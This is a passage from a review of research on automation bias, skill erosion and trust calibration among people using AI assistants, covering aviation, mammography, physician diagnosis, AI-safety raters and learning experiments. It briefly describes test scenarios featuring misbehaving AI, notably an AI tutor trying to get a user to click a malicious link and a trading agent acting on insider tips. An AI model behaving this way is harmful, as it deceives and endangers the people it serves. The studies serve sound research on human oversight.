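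Mosier's best-known example is the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg. The pilots apparently meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees and entered "–33", but the system was in a different mode and treated this as a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The aircraft hit a mountain several miles short of the airport. The display showed the number the pilots expected, and only the mode setting indicated that it was a descent rate rather than an angle.

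An office worker can miss a similar mismatch. If the summary of the customer service report had given both the 21% drop and the totals of 1,240 and 1,090 complaints, the worker could have found the error by dividing the difference, 150, by 1,240, which gives about 12%. But someone who reads each figure as a separate fact has no reason to do the division.

### Whether people miss the contrary evidence or dismiss it

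The students who obeyed false prompts may never have looked at the gauges, or they may have seen that the gauges contradicted the aid and trusted the aid more. Skitka tried to separate these explanations by making sure everyone saw both sources of information.

Seventy students imagined they were piloting an airliner when they heard a loud bang and smelled smoke. The computer reported a fire in the first engine, but the gauges showed that the second was failing. In each of 18 versions of this situation, the students learned how often the computer and the gauges were right, then chose which engine to shut down.

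On average, these students showed no preference for the computer, and they generally followed whichever source was more reliable. If people discount evidence that contradicts a computer, the students should have favoured it. Another 69 students, given a similar scenario about an overheating car, also showed no preference on average. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors mainly because they act before checking other sources.

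However, the scenarios were much easier than real flying. They described the conflict in plain words, stated how reliable each source was and gave the students no other tasks. People who weigh two sources fairly under those conditions could still misread a gauge during an emergency. The averages also hid differences between students in the airliner scenario, where some consistently leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges.

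These explanations call for different remedies. Showing the evidence next to the advice may help someone who fails to look at it, but it will help less when someone sees the evidence and explains it away. Alberdi (2009) warns that the term "over-reliance" can hide such differences and lead to ineffective remedies. Organisations tend to respond with training or new procedures, which do not address every cause.

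### Wrong ratings on mammograms

Radiologists can check advice against the evidence, since the image they must judge is on the screen. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

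| Radiologist's experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists performed almost equally well when the AI's suggestions were correct. Experience helped when the suggestions were wrong, but even the most experienced radiologists then gave the right rating less than half the time. A hospital that looked only at cases where the AI was right could easily conclude that junior radiologists with AI were as good as senior ones.

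These figures compare different mammograms, so part of the gap could be because the images with wrong suggestions were harder. They also don't show how the radiologists would have rated the same images without a suggestion. But experienced radiologists did much better than inexperienced ones on the images with wrong suggestions, which suggests many of those images contained enough evidence for a skilled radiologist to reject the advice.

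### Physicians with AI training

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether wrong advice from a language model misleads physicians who have learned about its weaknesses. The trial ran between June and August 2025 with 44 physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

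Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from short written descriptions. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, as well as their usual reference sources. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive unaltered recommendations and 22 to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group each answer came from.

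| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Raw difference | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −11.6 points | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −14.4 points | −18.3 points |

The 14-point deficit is a statistically adjusted estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7 points. The raw averages differ by 11.6 points, which is within that interval, so both figures support the same conclusion. The effect on the first-choice diagnosis was even larger.

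Both differences probably understate the harm from a single wrong recommendation, because they are averages over all six cases and only three included wrong advice. If that advice had no effect on the other three, the adjusted deficit on the affected cases was about 28 points. Consulting ChatGPT was also optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted it. If the wrong advice affected only those participants, their deficit on the affected cases was about 40 points.

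In the trial, 20 hours of training did not make physicians immune to wrong advice. All of them had the training, so the trial cannot show whether they would have done worse without it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a follow-up trial that tested an additional safeguard with 72 AI-trained physicians.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that any inaccurate information would have this effect. A physician might do just as badly after reading a mistaken referral letter or talking to a mistaken colleague. They accepted that the wrong recommendations did harm, but disputed that automation had anything to do with it.

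The trial cannot resolve this objection, because both groups received advice from ChatGPT. A third group without AI advice would help to measure the harm. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) included such a comparison, testing physicians with a language model against physicians with conventional resources. But this would only show whether wrong advice is worse than no advice, and Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu already expect that it is.

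To settle this, researchers would need to give physicians identical wrong recommendations and vary only the stated source. One group would be told that the advice came from an AI system, and another that it came from a colleague. Both groups would also need some correct recommendations, to check whether physicians follow one source more often whether it is right or wrong. If physicians accepted more of the wrong recommendations when these were attributed to AI, that would be evidence of a bias specific to automation. If the stated source made no difference, the objection would stand.

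Among the aviation experiments, Skitka's scenarios come closest to such a test. Their results somewhat support the objection, since the students had no general preference for the computer. However, the scenarios compared a computer with gauges, not with a person.

Employers might help by warning workers about AI's reliability if people defer to AI in particular, but if any ready-made answer misleads them, it would make more sense to have workers form their own view before they see one. Even if people give AI no special deference, a worker who consults an assistant thirty times a day receives far more advice than colleagues would have time to give, and so has more chances to accept a wrong answer.

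### Better overall, worse at correcting errors

Shi and colleagues' study of 416 raters, published in October 2026, included people who worked without help. The raters answered 3,957 questions about AI safety, such as whether an AI's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a task. Three people answered each question in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the group's.

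The study tested two forms of help. In the first, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet proposed up to three answers, each with a short reason. The answers appeared in random order, and raters could not see which one the model preferred. In the second, Google's model Gemini split the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. Raters could edit those answers and had to answer the remaining questions themselves.

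| Raters' accuracy | Proposed answers (Sonnet) | Smaller questions (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| All questions, without help | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| All questions, with help | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Questions the model got wrong, without help | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| Questions the model got wrong, with help | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Change on questions the model got right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |

The overall figures barely moved because two large changes nearly cancelled out. If a is the share of questions that the model answers correctly, the overall change is:

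overall change = a × (change where the model is right) + (1 − a) × (change where the model is wrong)

Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the questions. Its help therefore added about 4.8 points (0.653 × 7.3) where it was right and took away about 5.6 points (0.347 × 16.1) where it was wrong, for a net loss of 0.8 points. With the same effects, a model would need to be right about 69% of the time for its help to break even. At 90%, its help would raise overall accuracy by about 5 points, even though raters would still correct far fewer of the model's errors than they would alone. This assumes that the two effects stay the same as the model improves, but people might rely on a better model even more.

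Sonnet's proposed answers often included the right one, but raters rarely chose it when the model ranked another first. On yes-or-no questions about whether an AI was being deceptive, they picked the correct alternative only 11% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Raters could not have been following the model's ranking, which was hidden, or the order of the answers, which was random. The reasons given for the wrong answers probably persuaded them.

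One of these questions concerned a trading agent that bought shares after receiving insider tips and then told its manager that the tips had played a part. All three unaided raters correctly answered that the message was not deceptive. All three raters with Sonnet's help answered that it was deceptive, though they were less confident than the unaided raters. They seem to have doubted the advice but followed it anyway.

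Spending longer on a question did not guarantee a better answer either. For one question, raters had to choose which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. Unaided raters took 27 to 80 seconds and all chose correctly, while raters given Gemini's smaller questions took 57 to 347 seconds and all chose wrongly. Most of these smaller questions came with answers that favoured the wrong reply, so the raters were working through the model's reasoning instead of their own.

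People can also anchor on part of an answer. Another question asked for a Danish film director born a certain number of years after two other people. Gemini could identify the director, Nicolas Winding Refn, but the help it gave raters showed only the intermediate steps. Three raters each started from a different name that Gemini had filled in, and each arrived at a different wrong director. Shi and colleagues picked most of these examples because the help had an unusually large effect, so they show how help can mislead people but not how often it does.

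The comparisons between raters with and without help are observational. Shi and colleagues collected the data for each condition in a separate study and could not establish that they had assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Some groups were also small. For example, only 11 people judged the household robot tasks without help.

The groups with help did better where the model was right and worse where it was wrong, as one would expect if people were following the model. A difference in ability alone would not easily explain this, because a weaker group should have done worse on every kind of question. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

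The raters were helped by proposed answers or a structured form, and could not question the model in conversation. An office worker can ask an assistant to explain a figure or defend a claim, and the reply might expose an error or give the worker another persuasive reason to accept it.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study from the same research programme, shows that the form of help can matter. The researchers assembled 1,886 questions and offered raters help on a small set where OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was least confident. Some raters saw the model's two likeliest answers with explanations. Others saw the question split into subtasks and filled in the ones the model was unsure about. The table gives accuracy on the 122 questions the researchers kept for testing.

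| | No help | Two likeliest answers | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% | 35.8% |
| Model wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% | 20.5% |

Seeing the model's two most likely answers helped people substantially when the model was right. When it was wrong, the gain of 5.3 points was not statistically significant. Raters adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, so they only weakly distinguished right suggestions from wrong ones. They also tended to settle on the first suggestion, even when the second was correct.

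Wrong advice did not reduce accuracy here, unlike in the study by Shi and colleagues. This may be because the questions were so hard that people would have got most of them wrong anyway. Unaided raters answered only 19.3% of them correctly, compared with about 36% of the questions that the models got wrong in the later study.

Subtasks showed no such asymmetry, but they did not help much either. None of the differences from unaided work was statistically significant. GPT-5-mini wrote the final answer after combining its responses with the rater's, so these figures do not measure human judgement alone. In the later study, raters gave the final answer themselves, and a similar method reduced the number of errors they corrected.

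Splitting up a question can also leave out the most important part. In one conversation that Xu and colleagues used, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link while they discussed gardening. Raters had to judge whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. GPT-5-mini divided the task into ten questions about topics such as weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away, but none about the tutor's behaviour. With this form of help, the final answer was wrong for every test question about deception.

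## How reliance erodes the skill to recognise an error

A worker can open the right page, read it carefully and still not see that an answer is wrong. Suppose a customer service report says that the share of orders leading to a complaint fell from 8% to 6%, and the assistant writes that it "fell by 2%". The worker finds the table, sees the 8 and the 6, and approves the sentence. But the share fell by two percentage points, or 25%. Someone who regularly works out such changes by hand would probably notice the error, but someone who has left them to an assistant for two years may not.

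A worker can look at an assistant's answer and check it but still not recognise the error. If a worker succeeds at every other step 90% of the time, a drop in recognition from 90% to 60% cuts the share of errors they correct from 59% to 39%. Even perfect performance at the other steps would raise that share only to 60%. Reminders and extra time would do little to help such a worker.

### Bainbridge's argument

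Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) how automation can erode an operator's skill. She wrote about industrial plants where a computer runs the process and a human operator takes over when something abnormal happens. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator still has to handle the hard cases, but no longer gets practice for them from routine work.

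Physical skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who now only monitors a plant may control it like a beginner. When a reading then looks strange, the operator can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or their own correction was clumsy. Operators also usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which takes more skill than running the plant normally.

Knowledge fades too, because people find it harder to recall what they seldom use. Bainbridge argued that operators build this knowledge by acting on the process and seeing the results, and that they retain little from classroom teaching without practice. She warned that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. If she is right, experienced people will lose skill and newcomers will never acquire it.

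A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" because the operator can't repeat the calculations in real time and so can judge only whether the results seem acceptable.

Office workers are usually better placed than plant operators, because they can often spend an hour checking a doubtful figure. Bainbridge noted that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. Her point about knowledge applies to office workers more directly than her point about sudden takeovers. She also concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because they give operators the fewest chances to practise. She suggested having operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift.

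### Airline pilots without their computers

Bainbridge's paper is mostly reasoning, with few measurements. Researchers can test its argument on airline pilots, because they learn to fly by hand and then spend much of their careers supervising automation. In an experiment published in 1971, people learned to fly on instruments, stopped flying altogether and were tested four months later. Their hand-eye skills held up well, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations.

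Casner, Geven and colleagues looked for the same pattern in pilots who were still flying, but with automation, in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). Sixteen Boeing 747 pilots, averaging nearly 18,000 flying hours, flew a simulator with different amounts of automation switched on. Only two said they at least sometimes practised with all the main flying aids off. Even so, they mostly kept to their assigned course, speed and altitude without the autopilot or the display that tells pilots how to steer. They had more trouble holding their speed in the busy phase after an abandoned landing.

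The pilots did worse at the cognitive tasks that computers had taken over. Casner and colleagues had them navigate by radio beacons instead of the flight computer, and disabled the warnings for failed instruments without telling them. All sixteen had learned beacon navigation in training, but none still practised it. They strayed more than 300 feet from five of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of almost 4,700 feet. Their performance on the cognitive tasks was also related to how often their minds wandered while the automation was on, so staying mentally involved may help preserve these skills.

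Casner and colleagues had no test results from earlier in the pilots' careers and no comparison group that had kept practising. They inferred a loss of skill from the pilots' accounts of their training. The inference is plausible because the pilots once had to demonstrate these skills to qualify, but the study can't show how much skill they lost or how quickly.

Hand-eye skills may erode somewhat too. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), 126 airline pilots flew an approach by hand, and their accuracy differed significantly between groups with different levels of practice. The groups were short-haul and long-haul captains and first officers, who probably also differ in age and experience. For an office worker, the cognitive losses matter more, because checking a summary takes knowledge and reasoning.

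### Colonoscopy before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. In late 2021, four centres in Poland introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and then used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after the system was introduced.

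The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, and it remained significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

But other things changed besides the use of AI. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with and without AI. Busier doctors may have searched faster, but the researchers had no record of how long they spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they do much of the searching. The later patients included more men, who tend to have more adenomas,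 but they were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer. The researchers adjusted for age using only two groups, under 60 and 60 or over. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) likewise notes that a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes over the same months.

The results with AI switched on add to the doubt, because doctors then found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, below the 28.4% they had achieved before AI arrived. Randomised trials had found that such systems raise detection, so one would expect the rate to rise. The doctors' own searching may have worsened by more than the AI could make up, or adenomas may have been harder to find in the second period for some other reason. The difference between the two rates was not statistically significant, so it could also be chance.

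*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds an objection from published critics of the study. If doctors had lost skill, they should also have found fewer adenomas and fewer advanced adenomas per examination, but neither number showed a statistically significant fall. The objection is weaker than it sounds, because adenomas per examination fell by 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43, almost the same proportion as the drop in the detection rate. Advanced adenomas stayed level at about 0.06 per examination, but they are so rare that the data would also fit a fall of nearly half.

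Even if AI did cause the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that they became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without it. A doctor used to AI's help might search less thoroughly without it but could in principle start searching carefully again at once, whereas a doctor who had lost the ability to spot a flat adenoma would need practice. Researchers could test which had happened by showing doctors recorded examinations and paying them for each adenoma they found. If the doctors did as well as before, the problem would be a lack of effort.

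Nobody tested whether the doctors recovered after a period without AI. Yuichi Mori, one of the study's investigators, told Scientific American that more studies are needed to confirm the effect and that deskilling has no established solution.

Reviews of clinical deskilling have little other direct evidence to draw on. *AI in medicine* (2026), a scoping review, warns that performance may drop when doctors lose access to AI. Human-AI Coevolution's *Artificial intelligence in medicine*, an index entry on that review, lists three of its figures: the colonoscopy result, a 12% rise in false-positive recalls when radiologists received wrong AI prompts, and diagnostic reversals of more than 30% among pathologists under time pressure. The radiologists were using the AI when they made these commission errors, which people with intact skills can also make.

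Medical educators worry at least as much about people who are still learning. Medical Brief's *AI threat of 'de-skilling' for medical trainees* describes a review in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that distinguishes "de-skilled" doctors from "never-skilled" ones, who fail to develop essential abilities. The review also describes "mis-skilled" trainees, who adopt an AI's errors as their own knowledge. Such a trainee could miss an error because it matches what they already believe.

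### Skills that people never acquire

Failure to learn a skill is easier to test than loss of one, because researchers can randomly assign beginners to learn with or without an assistant. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two tasks that required a software library none of them had used before. Half had a chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

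Programmers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those without it, and did not finish the tasks significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding and explaining faults in code). Those without the assistant ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves, which probably taught them what the errors looked like. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, said the result suggested a possible threat to people's ability to understand when code is incorrect and why it fails. The sample was small and the comparison of question types was exploratory, but few other experiments come so close to measuring the skill needed to check an assistant's work.

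School mathematics shows the same contrast between practice and later performance. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews a 2025 trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Students who practised with a GPT-4 tutor scored 48% higher on the practice problems than those who practised without AI, but 17% lower on a later exam that everyone took unaided.

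Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar effect in adults after 10 to 15 minutes. In their largest experiment, people worked through 11 fraction problems with or without GPT-5. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had used GPT-5 solved 71% of these, and the others solved 77%. An earlier version of the experiment found a gap of 17 points, but it screened out weak participants using problems that the AI group could solve with help, so more of them remained in that group. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the corresponding rates were 76% and 89%.

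The adults without AI probably did better because they got 11 problems' worth of practice, which the others partly skipped. Forgetting is a less likely explanation, since the adults had presumably been taught fractions at school and only a quarter of an hour had passed. Those who had used AI may also have made less effort. In the largest experiment, they skipped 10% of the final problems and the others skipped 7%, though this difference was not statistically significant. Of the problems they attempted, the AI group solved about 79% and the others about 83%.

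Access to an assistant doesn't always lower later performance. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 704 people who also practised fractions. Those who practised with an ordinary assistant later solved 62% of problems unaided, compared with 65% for those who practised without one. The difference was not significant, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a real loss. This assistant gave a complete answer only when explicitly asked, and fewer than 40% of its users ever asked for one. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, 61% of users said they had mainly wanted answers.

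### How long the effects last

Most of the learning experiments lasted a single session. Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz right after the tasks, and Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effects they found would last for hours or days. The colonoscopy study covers a few months. None of these researchers retested people after a period of practice without AI, so their results can't show whether practice restores performance.

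*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* cites a longer study that is closer to the checking office workers do, because its participants judged whether claims were true. They did better while they had AI help, but their accuracy before receiving help did not detectably improve from one session to the next. Their accuracy on new items immediately after using AI declined over the weeks. They may have lost skill, or they may have put in less effort once the help was gone.

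People may also fail to notice that they have learned little. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a game either with an assistant or alone, and then everyone played unaided. Those who had had help did not reliably do better in the unaided rounds, but they rated their success in them higher than the others did. Among 97 participants, those who scored better with help tended to score worse without it (a correlation of −0.31). A manager who picks the worker with the best AI-assisted briefings to check everyone else's could therefore be picking the wrong person.

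### Ways of using an assistant that preserved learning

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the programmers with the assistant and sorted most of them into six patterns of use.

| How the programmers used the assistant | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
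| Repeatedly had it find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |

The 12 programmers who asked the assistant for explanations or concepts averaged about 69%, close to the 67% average of those who had no assistant. The other 12 who used the assistant averaged about 33%. Those who repeatedly asked it to fix errors were busy throughout, but they took the longest and had the lowest scores. Fixing errors teaches people to recognise them, and this group left that work to the assistant.

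Other experiments found similar differences. Liu and colleagues' participants who had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the fraction problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. In the disc game, only people who explained their own reasoning to the assistant in at least 40% of their messages did significantly better unaided than people who had never had help. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who requested AI help with logic puzzles did worse after it was removed, and requested it more often when it cost them less.

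The participants in these comparisons chose how to use the assistant, so the groups may have differed in ability beforehand. Someone who understands a subject is better able to ask a good question about it, and someone who is struggling has more reason to ask for the answer. Liu and colleagues found no significant difference between their groups in a short test beforehand, which makes a prior difference less likely in their case, but that test had only three easy problems.

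Better evidence comes from experiments that randomly assigned people to different versions of an assistant. In the school mathematics trial, a tutor designed to guide students instead of giving them answers largely prevented the drop in exam scores. Maier and colleagues left the assistant unrestricted but gave some people feedback after each problem on how much of the work they had handed over, what that meant for their practice, and what to watch for in their own understanding. People who received this feedback requested fewer complete answers and did better on the final test than those who did not. Their scores were only about as good as those of people who had practised without AI, so the feedback seems to have prevented a loss without producing a gain.

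Maier and colleagues also tried awarding fewer points for answers obtained with more help. This made people use the assistant less but did not improve their test results. An employer who simply discourages workers from using an assistant might see the same outcome, because asking less often doesn't help people learn if they still ask for finished answers.

Evidence from outside the laboratory covers longer periods but is harder to interpret. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of a programming practice site from 2018 to 2025 and checked which of them reached two supervised competitions that ban AI. Yao concludes that the qualifying rounds admitted people who used AI alongside their own practice and excluded those who used it to replace that practice. On the practice site, where nobody enforced a ban, both groups could submit equally good programs.

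## How trust drifts away from actual reliability

A worker who can spot a wrong percentage still has to decide which answers to check, because nobody has time to check them all. That decision depends partly on how much the worker trusts the assistant. Trust can direct checking to where it is most needed, but only if it is high where the assistant is reliable and low where it is not.

### What trust should match

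*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose if it fails. Reliance is a behaviour, and a person may trust a system but not use it because setting it up takes too long.

In Lee and See's account, trust rests on three kinds of information. Performance is what the system does, including its record of right and wrong answers. Process is how it works and whether its method suits the task. Purpose is what its designers built it to do. New users have seen little of a system's performance, so they may rely mostly on its stated purpose. Lee and See describe an experiment in which operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose had high trust in that purpose from the start.

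Lee and See use "calibration" to mean the match between a person's trust and a system's capabilities. Suppose an assistant handles three equally common tasks, and gets 99% of letters, 95% of report summaries and 80% of calculations from tables right. A worker who expects it to be right about 91% of the time on every task has the average correct, but trusts the calculations too much and the letters too little. This worker's trust lacks functional specificity, meaning that it does not distinguish between the system's functions. Another worker might rank the three tasks correctly but expect 92%, 91% and 90%. This worker's trust has poor resolution, meaning that large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust.

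Trust should also change when the situation does, which Lee and See call temporal specificity. An assistant may read typed reports well and scanned ones badly, or its developer may replace the underlying model overnight. A worker who bases trust only on the assistant's long-run record will not adjust to either.

### How successes and failures change trust

In the experiments that Lee and See review, a fault lowered operators' trust over a period of time, and trust recovered gradually once the fault was gone. An equation with this kind of inertia accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in how much operators relied on the automation. A simple learning rule behaves similarly:

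new trust = old trust + learning rate × (outcome − old trust)

The outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and the learning rate sets how much weight each outcome gets. With a learning rate of 0.1 and trust at 0.95, a failure lowers trust to about 0.86, and restoring it takes about ten successes in a row. A failure changes trust more than a success does here, even though the rule treats both outcomes alike, because a person who expects success learns little from another one.

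*Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration* found a comparable asymmetry when people worked with a robot on a series of five batteries. Trust started fairly high. When the robot always succeeded, trust rose over the series, but each change after the second battery was small. When the robot always failed, trust fell significantly between most consecutive batteries.

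Trust also depends on how predictable a system's faults are, which the rule leaves out. According to Lee and See, a small fault with unpredictable results can lower trust more than a large but constant one, and people will rely on a faulty system if they know about the fault in advance. By that logic, workers could adapt more easily to an assistant that misreads every scanned table than to one that occasionally misreads tables of any kind.

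### When a system gets better or worse

In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024) had people judge 300 times which colour dominated an image, with a recommendation from an automated aid. In one group, the aid's reliability fell from 100% to 50%, and trust fell with it. In another, trust fell even though reliability rose from 50%, equivalent to guessing, to 100%. Trust grew as the aid improved only when its reliability started at 70%. Rittenberg and colleagues concluded that trust is hard to recover after people have used an unreliable system, and that people should start using automation only once it is reliable enough.

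The participants never learned whether their answers were correct, so they had little to base their trust on. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, ran a similar task but recorded each person's own answer before showing the recommendation, so they could measure how often people switched to the aid's answer when the two disagreed. Among the 80 people they analysed, stated trust stayed flat both in the group whose aid improved and in the group whose aid got worse. Switching rose by roughly 2 percentage points per block of 50 images in the first group and fell by roughly 3 points per block in the second. Neither trend was significant alone, but the difference between them was.

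These participants may have noticed how often the aid agreed with them. If someone is right 70% of the time unaided, a perfect aid will agree with them on 70% of images, while an aid that guesses will agree on 50%. An office worker who asks an assistant for a figure without first estimating it has no answer of their own to compare it with.

In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) then told 80 people the right answer after every image, but trust still did not follow reliability. People who had started with a perfect aid trusted it more throughout, even after it had become no better than a coin toss. Their accuracy rose and fell with the aid's, but that doesn't show they noticed the changes, because someone who always accepts the aid's recommendation will be exactly as accurate as the aid.

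The task was artificial, and each trust rating came from one question. Other experiments show that people can tell a good system from a poor one. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, average trust was 3.14 with highly reliable advice and 2.30 with less reliable advice. People may find it harder to notice that a familiar system has changed than to judge a new one.

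### Why office work gives so little feedback

People can learn from an outcome only if they find out what it was. A worker who sends off a briefing seldom hears that its figures were right. Someone may notice a wrong figure months later without knowing that an assistant produced it. Lee and See mention an extreme case of delayed feedback in which the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene before the ship ran aground.

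If the worker treats every answer that draws no complaint as correct, the assistant will seem more reliable than it is:

apparent reliability = 1 − (error rate × share of errors that come to light)

If an assistant has an error rate of 5% and one error in five is discovered, it appears 99% reliable. If the error rate doubles to 10%, it still appears 98% reliable, so the worker is unlikely to notice the change.

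Deliberate checking gives workers feedback they otherwise lack, but small samples can mislead them. Suppose a worker checks 20 answers, finds no errors and concludes that the assistant is safe. If 5% of the assistant's answers are wrong, the chance of finding no errors in 20 answers is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The table assumes that a check reveals every error and that errors occur independently.

| True error rate | Chance that 20 checks find no error |
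|---|---|
| 1% | 82% |
| 2% | 67% |
| 5% | 36% |
| 10% | 12% |

The clean run is still evidence of a low error rate. A worker who had thought error rates of 1% and 5% equally likely should now put the chance of the lower rate at about 70%. But that leaves a 30% chance that the rate is 5%, which would mean about 20 errors in the next 400 answers.

### Why a good record on one task says little about the next

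The calculation also assumes that the next answers will be like the 20 the worker checked. That is often reasonable with a colleague, because someone who can do difficult work can usually do easier work of the same kind. The same inference often fails with AI. Researchers describe its abilities as a "jagged frontier" because a system may do well on tasks that people find hard and fail on ones they find easy.

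*Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* compared human and AI marks on 18 Vietnamese exams and found no significant correlation between how hard the exams were for people and how hard they were for the models. Human candidates had their lowest average on the 2025 mathematics exam, 4.78 out of 10, but the model Qwen3.5-27B scored 10. Eighteen exams are too few to rule out a weak relationship, but on these exams a worker's own sense of difficulty would have been little help in deciding what to check.

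*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants. A correct answer to one question is therefore weaker evidence than one might expect that the model will answer a near-identical question correctly.

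Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model had failed, so its error rates don't apply to ordinary office work. Across all the models, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. A worker who knew this could check answers about charts and photographs more closely, but couldn't learn it from a run of good text summaries.

A model's accuracy can also depend on how a question is worded. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* found that rewording the questions in a widely used test lowered the accuracy of six models by 7 percentage points on average, and by almost 20 points in law. The paper attributes much of the drop to models having seen the original questions in training. The six include DeepSeek-R1, released in early 2025, and the drop may be smaller for current models.

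People often reveal the limits of their knowledge by hesitating or asking for time to look something up, but an assistant often writes a wrong answer as smoothly as a right one. Lee and See note that people also base trust on features with no obvious link to capability, such as a website's colours or a formal photograph of an author. Fluent prose and a friendly manner may affect trust in a similar way.

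Workers might learn an assistant's weak spots through experience, but this gets harder as the assistant improves. In *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, 24 people observed a model that identified one letter better than another. When the model was right 60% of the time overall, they trusted it significantly more on its better letter. When it was right 90% of the time, they trusted it about equally on both. With fewer errors, participants had less evidence of where the model was weak.

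### What people do after seeing errors

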